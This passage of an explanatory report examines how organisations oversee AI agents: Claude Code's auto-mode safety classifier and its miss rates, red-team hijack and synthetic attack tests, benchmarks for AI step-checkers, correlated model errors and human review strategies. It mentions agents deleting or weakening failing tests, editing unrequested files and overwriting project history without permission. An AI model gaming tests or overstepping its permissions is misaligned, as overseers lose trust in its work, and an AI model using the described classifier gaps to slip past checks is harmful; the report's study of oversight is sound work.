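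Privacy is harder to deal with. An agent that works on patient notes or complaints will copy personal details into its log, and an audit log may be kept long after those details have served their original purpose. Auditors would like to keep everything, but European data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

Deleting an old entry from a log with chained hashes breaks the chain. The usual solution is to store the sensitive text separately and put only its hash in the log. The organisation can then delete the text and leave the chain intact, although nobody can check that step afterwards. It should add a random value to the text before calculating the hash, and delete that value with the text. Otherwise, someone could work out a short deleted entry, such as a patient's name, by hashing a list of names until one matched.

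The same records show what employees do. A log of when an approval prompt appeared and when the analyst clicked can reveal approvals that took one second, which would be valuable evidence of whether anyone was reading. A manager could use the same data to rank staff by speed. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs its agreement before introducing software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

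Monitoring can also make the records less reliable. If analysts know their manager measures how long they spend on each step, some will leave the screen open while they do something else. The organisation could report these times only for whole teams and promise in advance not to use them in appraisals, although this would make it harder to help the person who approves everything. If staff don't trust that promise, they may do the work with an AI system on their own phones, and the organisation would have no record of it.

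## How well can AI systems check the steps of other AI systems?

An AI checker can read all 4,000 step records the organisation keeps each month, including the ones no fixed rule can test. Organisations use such checkers both to stop an agent before it does damage, such as deleting a shared database, and to notice errors in its work. The unit slip in the medical briefing damages nothing on the computer where it happens, so a checker that looks only for dangerous actions is unlikely to stop it.

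### Is this action dangerous?

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to check for dangerous actions, but most actions never reach it. The agent can read and search files without this check, and it can also edit files inside the project folder because the user can review those edits later. The classifier covers the rest, such as shell commands and network requests.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the exact commands the agent wants to run. In the version that Anthropic described in March, it did not receive the agent's explanations or the results that tools returned. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve a command, and hostile text on a web page can't reach it. The classifier also did worse in tests when it was given this material. But without it, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked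 up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic has since added some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block, including destroying data, weakening security and skipping a required review. A clear request from the user can override most of them. The main absolute prohibition is on sending code or secrets to an outside destination, which a user can do only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally. Organisations can add other absolute prohibitions.

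After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If there is no user to ask, it ends the session instead.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter blocks any action that might be dangerous, and a slower stage rechecks the blocked actions. In Anthropic's March tests, the slower stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. But it also released some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, raising misses from 6.6% to 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might mistake a request to tidy up a pull request for permission to overwrite the project's history.

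### Evidence from real sessions and outside testers

Besides running the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic compared manually approved and auto-mode sessions from real use in May and June 2026, all of which its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, on which deleting rows from a live database scores 7.

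Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic also sells the product, and it used a model to grade the sessions. If that model misses the same kinds of harm as the classifier, the count would omit some of the harm that auto mode let through.

The two percentages are also hard to compare because both are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its safety systems flagged each kind of session. If the systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would occur in about 0.6 manual sessions and 0.7 auto-mode sessions per 1,000, so manual approval would be slightly safer.

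Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier on synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had already shown Anthropic some of these attacks, so the fall is weaker evidence of improvement. But on a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened version caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

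Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack an agent in auto mode through content it read, and none succeeded. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when Claude Code ran without any permission checks, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of that result.

Auto mode would not have caught the unit error. The model converted the figure in its own text, so the classifier would have had no command to check. Even if the agent had used a script, the classifier described in March would not have had access to the trial's table.

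### Is this step correct?

A checker can check only whether the outcome, "about 70% less common", is right, or it can check each of the eight steps. When checking steps, it is most useful to identify the earliest wrong one, because later steps may be wrong only as a result of it.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues did much to establish this approach in mathematics with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their public data set holds about 800,000 human verdicts on steps from 75,000 solutions, and other researchers have used it to train checkers. A later test, ProcessBench, contains 3,400 solutions. The checker must either name the earliest wrong step or declare the whole solution sound. As *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, the score combines two results:

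F1 = 2 × a × b / (a + b),

where a is the share of faulty solutions in which the checker names the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes. A checker that approves everything has a perfect b but an a of zero, so it scores zero.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) tested four models on ProcessBench's grade-school problems. The models found the first wrong step in 46–81% of faulty solutions and passed 79–98% of sound ones, using a plain check of the whole solution. The model that found the most errors also raised the most false alarms, and the one that found the fewest raised the fewest.

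Which checker is better for an organisation depends on how many alarms its staff can investigate. Of the 500 monthly briefings, about 75 are faulty and 425 are sound. A less sensitive checker that flags 46% of the faulty briefings and 2% of the sound ones would produce about 43 alarms, roughly 35 of them for faulty briefings. Staff with 40 hours available, enough to read 60 briefings, could investigate them all. A more sensitive checker that flags 81% of the faulty briefings and 21% of the sound ones would produce about 150 alarms, 61 of them for faulty briefings. Staff could investigate only 60 of the 150 and would find about 24 faulty briefings. The less sensitive checker would therefore lead to more corrections.

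These rates come from easy problems. According to *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), ProcessBench also showed that several checkers trained on step labels performed poorly on harder mathematics.

### Finding the error in an agent's work

An agent's trace is harder to judge than a mathematical solution because a step, such as a reasonable search that finds nothing, can be useless without being a mistake. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. Two experts working separately agreed on 89% of steps, while three leading models agreed with the final labels on 67–72%. The models' figures may be inflated, because the experts could consult the models' labels on the hardest tasks. Models tended to call steps correct and had trouble telling harmless exploration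 from error.

In Who&When, a widely used test, the checker must find the decisive error in each of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed, though reasonable people can disagree about which step that was. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table, but another left out a film listed in it, so the final answer was five instead of six. This is much like the 2.4 example, because the source was correct and the later steps relied on a misreading of it.

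To find such errors, DeFA has a model first map which steps used the results of earlier ones. The model then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects, and picks the error that best explains the failure. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 126 of the same runs, but had each model simply read the run and name a step.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the medical briefing. The researchers collected 2,790 runs in which agents searched the web and put together an answer. Of the runs that succeeded, 36.9% still contained a faulty step. The researchers built a test called TELBench from 1,000 faulty runs. Their checking method lists the claims an agent makes, compares each with the evidence in the trace, and follows the unsupported ones to the answer. In the briefing,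 that list would include "2.4 per 1,000", which conflicts with the trial's table.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, used fewer resources by training a small program on labelled failures to rank the steps of a run by how likely each was to be the decisive error. One of their tests used TraceElephant, a set of 218 natural failures.

| Test, with errors that arose naturally | Checker | Runs in which it named the right step |
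|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, reading once | 15–18% |
| Who&When, 184 runs | The same models with Deng and colleagues' method | 49–53% |
| Who&When, 126 runs | GPT-5.5, reading once | 45% |
| Who&When, 126 runs | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, reading once | 45–50% |
| TELBench, 1,000 runs | GPT-5.4, reading once | 15% |
| TELBench, 1,000 runs | A Claude Sonnet model with Wang and colleagues' method | 24% |
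| TraceElephant, 218 runs | Duan and colleagues' trained program | 27% |

Scores on all 184 runs are not directly comparable with scores on the 126 that Zhao and colleagues kept, because the 58 they left out differ in format and length. But even the best current models missed the decisive step about half the time.

Near misses are more common. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the error in 69–72% of the Who&When runs. That could help someone search a run of a hundred steps, but it would help little with the briefing, where three steps either side of step five covers every step except the first.

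All of these agent runs contained a known failure or error, so the checker only had to find it. An organisation doesn't know which of its briefings are faulty, and the table doesn't show how many sound ones each checker would flag. False alarms may be a problem, since only about half of the passages that GPT-5.4 flagged on its own in Wang and colleagues' results were errors.

### Planted errors are easier to find

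Checkers find errors planted by researchers far more often than natural ones. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then introducing a fault. The three models that Deng and colleagues tested on 300 of these runs identified the right step in 68–72% of them after one reading, compared with 15–18% of the natural failures. Duan and colleagues' program found 91% of planted errors, compared with 27% of the natural ones in TraceElephant.

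Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a likely reason. In two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, a simple program that looked at the words of one step at a time picked out 95–100% of the planted errors. Because it never compared steps, it can't have checked whether they were right, and had instead learned what a planted error looks like.

In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the planted error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but they depended on where the text stopped. When Xu and Gao added further reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of the ordinary models they tested fell by at most nine.

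On another set of failures, a similar word-based program scored higher than GPT-4.1 on planted errors (66% vs. 48%) but much lower on natural ones (20% vs. 55%). The planted and natural failures also involved different kinds of task, which may explain some of the reversal.

When an organisation tests its checker with planted errors, those errors may be written in a slightly different style from the agent's work. The checker may then respond to the style and still miss the agent's own mistakes. One precaution is to see whether a simple word-based program can find the planted errors. If it can, the test is too easy. It is safer to reuse real mistakes that people have already found in the agent's work.

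### How useful are AI code reviewers?

At some companies, AI tools now comment on most pull requests, so code review shows how AI checkers perform in everyday work. Researchers usually can't tell whether a comment was right, so they look at whether the programmer changed the code afterwards. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that, among comments it counted as valid, 60% of those from people led to a change, compared with between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from AI tools, depending on the tool. AI comments led to changes more often when they addressed particular lines and consisted mostly of code. Newer tools may do better.

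Developers can act on a wrong AI comment or ignore a correct one, so how often they act on comments is not a reliable measure of how often the comments are right. The least experienced developers acted on AI comments at five times the rate of the most experienced, perhaps because they needed more help or were less able to recognise a bad suggestion.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45% of the 281 pull requests that only AI tools had commented on, and 68% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. Projects closed 98 pull requests in the AI-only review group without merging them. In 60% of those, at most 30% of the comments raised anything important, such as a crash or a security hole.

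The measure is rough because it relies heavily on keywords and counts some security scanners as reviewers. It also doesn't show that useless comments led people to abandon the work, since the researchers did not examine comments on merged pull requests. Perhaps no person had commented on those 98 changes because nobody wanted them.

A more specific complaint is that AI reviewers lack context. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 54% of respondents said that AI comments were incomplete at least half the time. Respondents attributed wrong comments to the AI missing unwritten knowledge about the project (32%) and code or documents outside the pull request (28%). Giving the AI reviewer access to more material can help with the missing code and documents, but not with knowledge that nobody has written down.

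### When the author and the checker miss the same thing

Having a model reread its own work is the least promising way to add a second check. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own answers when they corrected the same errors in other people's text, and it reports an average blind spot of 64.5%. It may therefore help to open a fresh session and present the work as somebody else's.

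Checking in a fresh session won't help if the model misreads the trial's table every time, and another company's model may misread it too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base design. More accurate models also had more mistakes in common, so an organisation that picks the two best models may choose two that make many of the same mistakes.

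*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of AI judge and found that both made errors in the same places, even with each company's more capable model. Some of this overlap may come from unclear instructions or disagreement among the human raters, which no choice of model would fix.

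Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of the month's 80 faulty steps, which is 24 steps. Let q be the share that each one misses, and r the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, they miss steps independently, and if r is 1, they miss exactly the same ones. The share that both miss is

q² + r × q × (1 − q).

| Correlation between misses | Faulty steps that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
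| 0.2, as among human forecasters | 11 |
| 0.77, as among the three models | 20 |
| 1 | 24 |

If the checkers are independent, the second catches 17 of the 24 steps the first missed, but it catches only four if their correlation is 0.77. The correlation for steps in a briefing could be quite different from the one for forecasts. But a manager who sees two approvals and multiplies the miss rates will be too confident unless the correlation is close to zero.

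The same problem arises between the author and the checker. Any error left in a finished briefing is one that the agent did not notice, so a similar model is likely to miss it too. The agent had no chance to catch a planted error, which may be another reason why checkers find planted errors more easily.

### Better checkers, and how to test them

Choosing a checker from a different developer should help a little. Showing it the sources will probably help more, since even a perfect checker could not tell that the 2.4 was per 100 without the trial's table. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an AI judge that flagged a faulty answer only after it was also given the three passages behind the answer. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), TraceElephant found gains of up to 76.5% in locating errors when the checker had full records instead of the agents' outputs alone.

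A step checker needs different information from Anthropic's classifier, from which Anthropic hides tool results. Whether an agent may delete a folder depends mainly on what the user asked for, but a step checker needs the source to tell whether a figure is right. It can still do without the agent's explanations. For example, it could receive the table and the converted figure, but not the agent's assurance that it had converted everything to a common unit.

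Developers could also train models to produce work that is easy to verify. OpenAI researchers tried this in 2024 by training a model to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a smaller model could check. People working under time pressure also judged these solutions more accurately, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. It is unclear whether this would work for a medical briefing. The analyst's rule that the agent must copy each figure with its denominator gives some of the same benefit without training.

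Organisations need to measure how well their chosen checker works. Using another model for this is cheap, but Zhao and colleagues warn that a model that both writes the answer key and takes the test is grading its own work. In part of their own benchmark's answer key, a fault counted only if two models had both named it. Either model would therefore have found every fault in that part, however poor its judgement. Even agreement between models from different companies may only reflect shared preferences.

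Human answer keys avoid this but take a long time to make. In Wang and colleagues' study, seven experts each spent more than 300 hours on the 2,790 runs, which is at least 45 minutes per run on average. Checking every step of a briefing takes slightly less, at 40 minutes. If an organisation spent all 40 of its monthly checking hours on an answer key for 60 randomly chosen briefings, it would find only about nine faulty ones. A checker that catches half of all faults and one that catches 80% could both easily catch six of those nine.

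The organisation therefore needs to save every real fault that its staff find, along with some sound briefings so that it can measure false alarms. It should rerun the checker on this collection whenever the supplier changes the model. The people who adjust the checker shouldn't see all of the collection, for the same reason that Apollo kept some of its attacks from Anthropic.

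## How can an organisation use limited human attention well?

An organisation can rerun its AI checker as often as it likes, but its skilled people have limited time to read. Some people think a person should review everything an AI system produces, some think human review is a waste of time, and others think people should read only what matters most.

### Everything, nothing or a selection

The security organisation OWASP says in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that every AI-generated change should have a human owner who reads, understands and approves it, and that an AI system's approval doesn't count. Its main practical reason is that agents often change files nobody asked them to touch, and reviewers focused on the requested change miss the others. Agents also sometimes get past a failing test by deleting or weakening it. A reviewer who uses the agent's description and test results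 to choose what to read could therefore miss the worst changes.

Defra, the UK's environment department, calls human review of AI-generated code essential and requires a second reviewer where security is critical.

Newman and colleagues also list Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, among those that require human review. But of the eight proposals in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), on which its members voted in August, one would have banned AI-assisted contributions, and at least three would have allowed them if contributors understood what they submitted. These three made the author responsible for understanding the work and didn't require a second person to read it. In Debian's published count (2026), 273 voters preferred one of these three to the ban, and 111 preferred the ban.

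Supporters of the ban objected to reviewing everything because newcomers can now submit far more than volunteers can read. They added that newcomers who depend on AI may never learn enough to replace the reviewers who burn out.

The software company StrongDM has gone to the opposite extreme. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction to its agents: "Code **must not** be reviewed by humans." This makes sense if human review mostly adds delay and false reassurance. Anthropic's hired testers, for example, would have added almost nothing to what its classifier caught. A company that forbids human review must also build reliable tests, because it can't count on a reviewer to catch what they miss. But the rule depends entirely on those tests, and some work, such as the medical briefing, has no test suite. If nobody ever reads the work, the organisation also won't learn what its automatic checks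 miss.

Most reviewers seem to be moving towards selective review. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 57% said they were now more selective about what they looked at within a pull request. 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Meta has built a system called RADAR to automate the review of low-risk code.

As part of its rule, OWASP also calls for extra scrutiny of files that run automatically, such as deployment scripts, and for named reviewers for the most sensitive ones. Whether an organisation should go further and leave some work unread depends on how well it can predict where the faults are.

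### What a good ranking is worth

Suppose an organisation's agents take 10,000 steps a week, of which 100 are faulty. Reviewers who spend ten seconds on each step need about 28 hours to check them all. If they catch 14% of the faults, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, they find 14.

They could instead rank the steps by risk and read only the top 500. Unit conversions, steps that use a source new to the agent, and steps that an AI checker flags as doubtful might rank higher. Suppose these 500 steps contain 60 of the 100 faults. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 25 hours, and if reviewers catch 70% of the faults they read, they find 42.

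| How reviewers spend their time | Faults they see | Detection rate | Hours | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds on all 10,000 steps | 100 | 14% | 28 | 14 |
| Three minutes on 500 steps, good ranking | 60 | 70% | 25 | 42 |
| Three minutes on 500 steps, weak ranking | 20 | 70% | 25 | 14 |
| Three minutes on 500 steps, ranking no better than chance | 5 | 70% | 25 | 3 or 4 |
| Three minutes on 500 steps, good ranking but careless reading | 60 | 14% | 25 | 8 |

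These numbers are all assumptions, but they show how well the ranking has to work. Let r be the share of all faults that the ranking places in the top 500, and d the share of those that reviewers detect. Reading the top 500 then catches more faults than a ten-second glance at everything only if r × d is above 0.14. If d is 70%, the ranking has to put at least 20 faults in the top 500, four times as many as a random selection would contain.

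Reviewing a short list also produces fewer false alarms. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 3% of sound steps, about the share of commands that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work. Glancing at every step would produce nearly 300 false alarms a week, and investigating them at five minutes each would take another 25 hours. Reviewing only the top 500 steps would produce about 13 false alarms.

A ranking should account for the harm a fault would cause as well as its likelihood. A step with a 10% chance of a £50 mistake has an expected cost of £5, while a step with a 1% chance of a £10,000 mistake has an expected cost of £100. The second step deserves attention first, even though it is much less likely to be wrong.

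Ranking also has less obvious risks. Newman and colleagues warn that directing reviewers to particular places may make them worse at finding defects on their own. A ranking that learns from past faults will also keep directing people to the places they already check. If reviewers often look at units, they will find unit errors, and the ranking will give units higher priority. If nobody has ever looked for missing trials, the ranking will have no examples of them to learn from.

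### Why some checks should be random

Even with the good ranking, 40 faults remain in the 9,500 steps that nobody reads. The organisation would not see these faults in its records, because every fault its reviewers found came from the top of the list. It can learn about the rest only by reading some steps chosen at random.

Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen steps and find no faults. If the true fault rate is f and the reviewers miss nothing, the chance of finding no faults is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 1%, so the organisation can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of steps are faulty.

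Real reviewers miss things, so the calculation has to include their detection rate:

(1 − d × f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3 / (n × d),

where n is the number of steps in the sample. At 70% detection, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.4%. At 14%, it rises to about 7%. So the same clean sample could mean that no more than 100 of the week's 10,000 steps are faulty, or that as many as 700 are, depending on how well people read.

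Finding no faults in a sample of the unread steps can't show that the ranking catches everything. In the example, about 0.4% of the unread steps are faulty. Reviewers who catch 70% of the faults they see would find none in a sample of 300 about 40% of the time. But if a new version of the model raised the fault rate to 5%, a sample of the same size would almost certainly reveal the increase.

Reviewing 300 steps at three minutes each takes 15 hours. Over four weeks, that is 75 steps and a little under four hours a week. If reviewers take that time from the ranked reading, they lose at most about six catches a week, and probably fewer because they would skip the lowest-ranked steps.

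Software should choose the sample of steps for review only after the work is finished, so that nobody can take extra care over the steps that reviewers will read. The sample should come from many briefings, because an agent that misreads a table may make several related mistakes in the same briefing. Reviewers should also sometimes examine a whole briefing, including the sources, because a sample of steps can't include a search that the agent never ran.

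### Planting errors to measure detection

All of these calculations depend on the detection rate, which an organisation can measure by seeding the work with known errors. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, they have caught 70%.

Airports have used the method for years. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and reveals that it was a test after the screener responds. Managers can measure detection during normal shifts, and screeners get practice with objects they almost never see otherwise.

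This practice may matter because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a laboratory experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The result suggests that reviewers may read more carefully when they expect to find something, although the volunteers were not professional screeners and checking a calculation is different from searching a picture.

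A random sample of 300 steps might contain one or two real errors. If a manager plants 15 more, reviewers will meet errors far more often than usual and may become more alert. The measured detection rate would then be too high for ordinary weeks. One answer is to keep planting errors all year, so that the extra alertness becomes part of normal work and the measured rate reflects how reviewers usually perform.

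Fifty seeded errors also give only a rough estimate of the reviewers' catch rate. If they catch 35, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. This is enough to tell good reading from rubber-stamping, but not to compare individuals. If ten reviewers see five errors each, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors on average has a one-in-six chance of catching all five and a nearly even chance of catching three or fewer.

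Someone who knows the subject has to write errors that look real. At 15 minutes each, 50 errors take about 12 hours to write, and reviewers spend another two and a half hours reading them. Reusing real faults from earlier work would save much of the writing time.

The tests can also reduce trust, because reviewers may feel that their employer is setting traps for them. If the organisation punishes missed errors, reviewers will protect themselves by flagging everything, so it has to count false alarms too. Reviewers may also start to dismiss real faults as "probably another test". It should help to tell staff in advance that the tests exist, reveal each test straight after the reviewer responds, and report results only for the whole team.

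A seeded error can also do harm if the reviewer misses it. For example, a doctor might read a wrong bleeding rate that someone planted in a live briefing. An organisation can avoid this danger by planting errors only in copies that it never sends out.

### What reviewers say would help

Planting errors and reading more selectively do nothing about the amount of poor work that reaches reviewers. Newman and colleagues asked developers which remedies they had used or seen, and which two were the most helpful. The list had 14 remedies that did not depend on AI review, including these:

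| Remedy | Used or seen in use | Chosen as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended and decided | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Require work to be ready before asking for review | 41% | 15% |
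| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Improve the tools for deciding what to review first | 17% | 8% |
| Hold discussions about review culture | 22% | 3% |

The two most popular remedies move work from the reviewer to the author. This can save time overall if the author already knows the answer. For example, an author might need five minutes to explain a choice that would take a reviewer 20 minutes to work out. A pre-submission check also came first in a separate question about AI review, and 69% of respondents had used one or seen one in use. One engineering manager asks his team to run a shared review agent before submitting anything, then asks the AI system the same questions himself to see whether they did.

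In the briefing, the analyst would do the author's check by opening the unit conversion before she passes the work on. But she could instead ask an AI system to do the check and forward its answer unread. The remedy works only if authors come to understand their own work, and the survey can't show whether they do.

Respondents wanted management to reward review and record what experienced colleagues know. Newman and colleagues suggest citing people's review work in their performance appraisals. But written guidance can backfire. One interviewee said agents sometimes followed documented decisions far more strictly than anyone had intended.

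Newman and colleagues also compared eight ways of directing attention, and the results were close. The estimated chance that a respondent would rank a method first ranged from 16% each for being selective within a pull request and setting aside more time, to 9% for doing related reviews together. If all eight were equally helpful, each would score 12.5%. Assessing risk scored 13%, so the survey gives little reason to prefer it to spending more time on review.

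These are opinions about what helped, and Newman and colleagues say they did not measure whether any of the remedies worked. Respondents were answering as reviewers, so they may also have preferred remedies that give the extra work to somebody else. Three of the five most popular choices require more work from authors.

### Testing whether anyone understands the work

An organisation could check whether authors understand their work by asking them to explain it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, from October 2026, proposes a formal version of this for companies that develop advanced AI systems.

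An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a new component, and studies it without telling the team. The auditor then calls the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to produce answers. At least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important point. Nobody has to explain why an AI model behaves as it does internally, since the whole field understands little about that.

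The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. A failure stops the release of anything that depends on the work until the team fills the gap. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. These penalties fall on the organisation, and the proposal rules out disciplining individuals.

The number of audits needed depends on how common the problem is. If people can't explain a quarter of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If they can't explain 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits. With five people in each 90-minute meeting, 17 audits would take almost 130 hours of staff time, plus the auditors' preparation. An AI company could easily spare that time each quarter, but the organisation behind the briefings would need a quicker check. It might pick ten of its 500 monthly briefings and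 spend ten minutes on each, asking the analyst how the agent reached the main figure.

In the faulty briefing, the question would be how the trial's 2.4 became a rate per 1,000. An analyst who had read only the finished text couldn't answer, and would probably find the error when she tried. But an analyst who understands unit conversion could describe the correct method without noticing that the agent hadn't followed it. The audit tests people's understanding, so she could pass it even though the work was wrong.

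The paper's evidence that understanding is at risk comes from 2,135 code repositories at 224 organisations working on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code the median regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, mostly with automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and under 30% later, though the later figure was about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. The rate stayed at around 80% for other contributors' work that showed no sign of AI use.

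On AI-assisted work, comments per line fell to 36% of their early 2024 level, which the paper treats as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. But reviewers may be making as much effort as before and spreading it over much more code. If a contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and receives the same number of comments, comments per line fall to 35% of the old level. Each line still gets less attention, but urging reviewers to try harder would not fix that.

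None of these figures measures understanding, and nobody has yet carried out a comprehension audit. The hope in the paper is that people will read more carefully if they know they may have to explain their work. The paper cites a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The audits could still fail. Auditors need to know almost as much as the team, and few people do. An auditor whose income depends on the company may also be reluctant to stop a release. Nobody knows whether teams that pass make fewer mistakes.

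### Making each finding useful later

If a skilled reviewer spends an hour finding a fault, the organisation should get more from that hour than one corrected briefing. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied what people need from audit records they have to act on. They showed four specialists in AI risk, all from online commerce, the records of 71 students who had tried to make a shopping assistant fail.

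Besides a list of failures, the specialists wanted to know what the students had tested, how each finding had come about and whether they could repeat the same test after a fix. A single summary score would have served none of them well, because one looked first at the most severe failures, another at the most common, and a third at privacy and fairness problems, however rare.

Park and colleagues conclude that a record should preserve the whole test, the reason for the verdict and the versions of all the AI systems involved, including those that helped with the audit. Otherwise, a fall in failures next month could mean either that the product has improved or that the checker has got worse.

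The record of the conversion error would contain the trial's table, the agent's wrong output of 2.4, the correct answer of 24 and a sentence about the lost factor of ten. Whenever the organisation changed the model or the instructions, a script could rerun the conversion and check for the same error, so a person wouldn't have to look for it again.

A record should also show how much of the verdict came from a person. In the study, one AI system suggested whether each conversation contained a failure, and a second drafted the report. When the first system flagged a failure, the students chose the same category 96% of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged.

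With AI help, the average share of attempts that students recorded as successful rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But the students decided for themselves what counted as a success, and the AI system flagged 89% of the assisted conversations. Some of the rise may come from students agreeing with the system when it wrongly flagged a failure. Professional auditors might take more care than students in 12-minute classroom sessions. Still, an organisation could ask its auditors to write down their own verdict before they see the AI system's, so that it can measure how often the two agree independently.

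### Who watches single steps and who watches the pattern

The analyst who reads one briefing is unlikely to notice that the agent has misread the same table layout in 11 others. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into three layers. In their radiology example, a radiologist corrects the AI system's report on one patient. A system designer looks for declining performance across many patients and may retrain the system, and a compliance officer can use patient reports to order changes.

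Applied to the briefings, the division might look like this:

| Layer | Who | What they examine | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The analyst | High-risk steps in one briefing | Correct it or hold it back |
| Systemic | The owner of the workflow | Random samples, seeded errors and past faults from all briefings | Change the instructions, the ranking or the automatic checks |
| Compliance | Someone outside the team | Whether the promised checks took place | Require changes or suspend the workflow |

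One person can hold more than one of these roles, as may be necessary in a small organisation, but each task needs a named person assigned to it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found that two people were formally in charge of oversight and that each might leave the job to the other. They tested whether the template was practical in four fields, but not whether it reduced errors.

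Writing a rule against a recurring slip can deal with more faults than spending the same time on real-time checks. In the earlier example, four hours spent on the ranked list would cover 80 steps and find about seven faults. If the workflow's owner spent those four hours writing a rule against a slip that causes ten faults a week, and the rule worked, it would prevent ten faults a week until the source tables or the model changed. Organisations may still be tempted to put all their hours into the real-time layer, because corrected briefings are easy to count.
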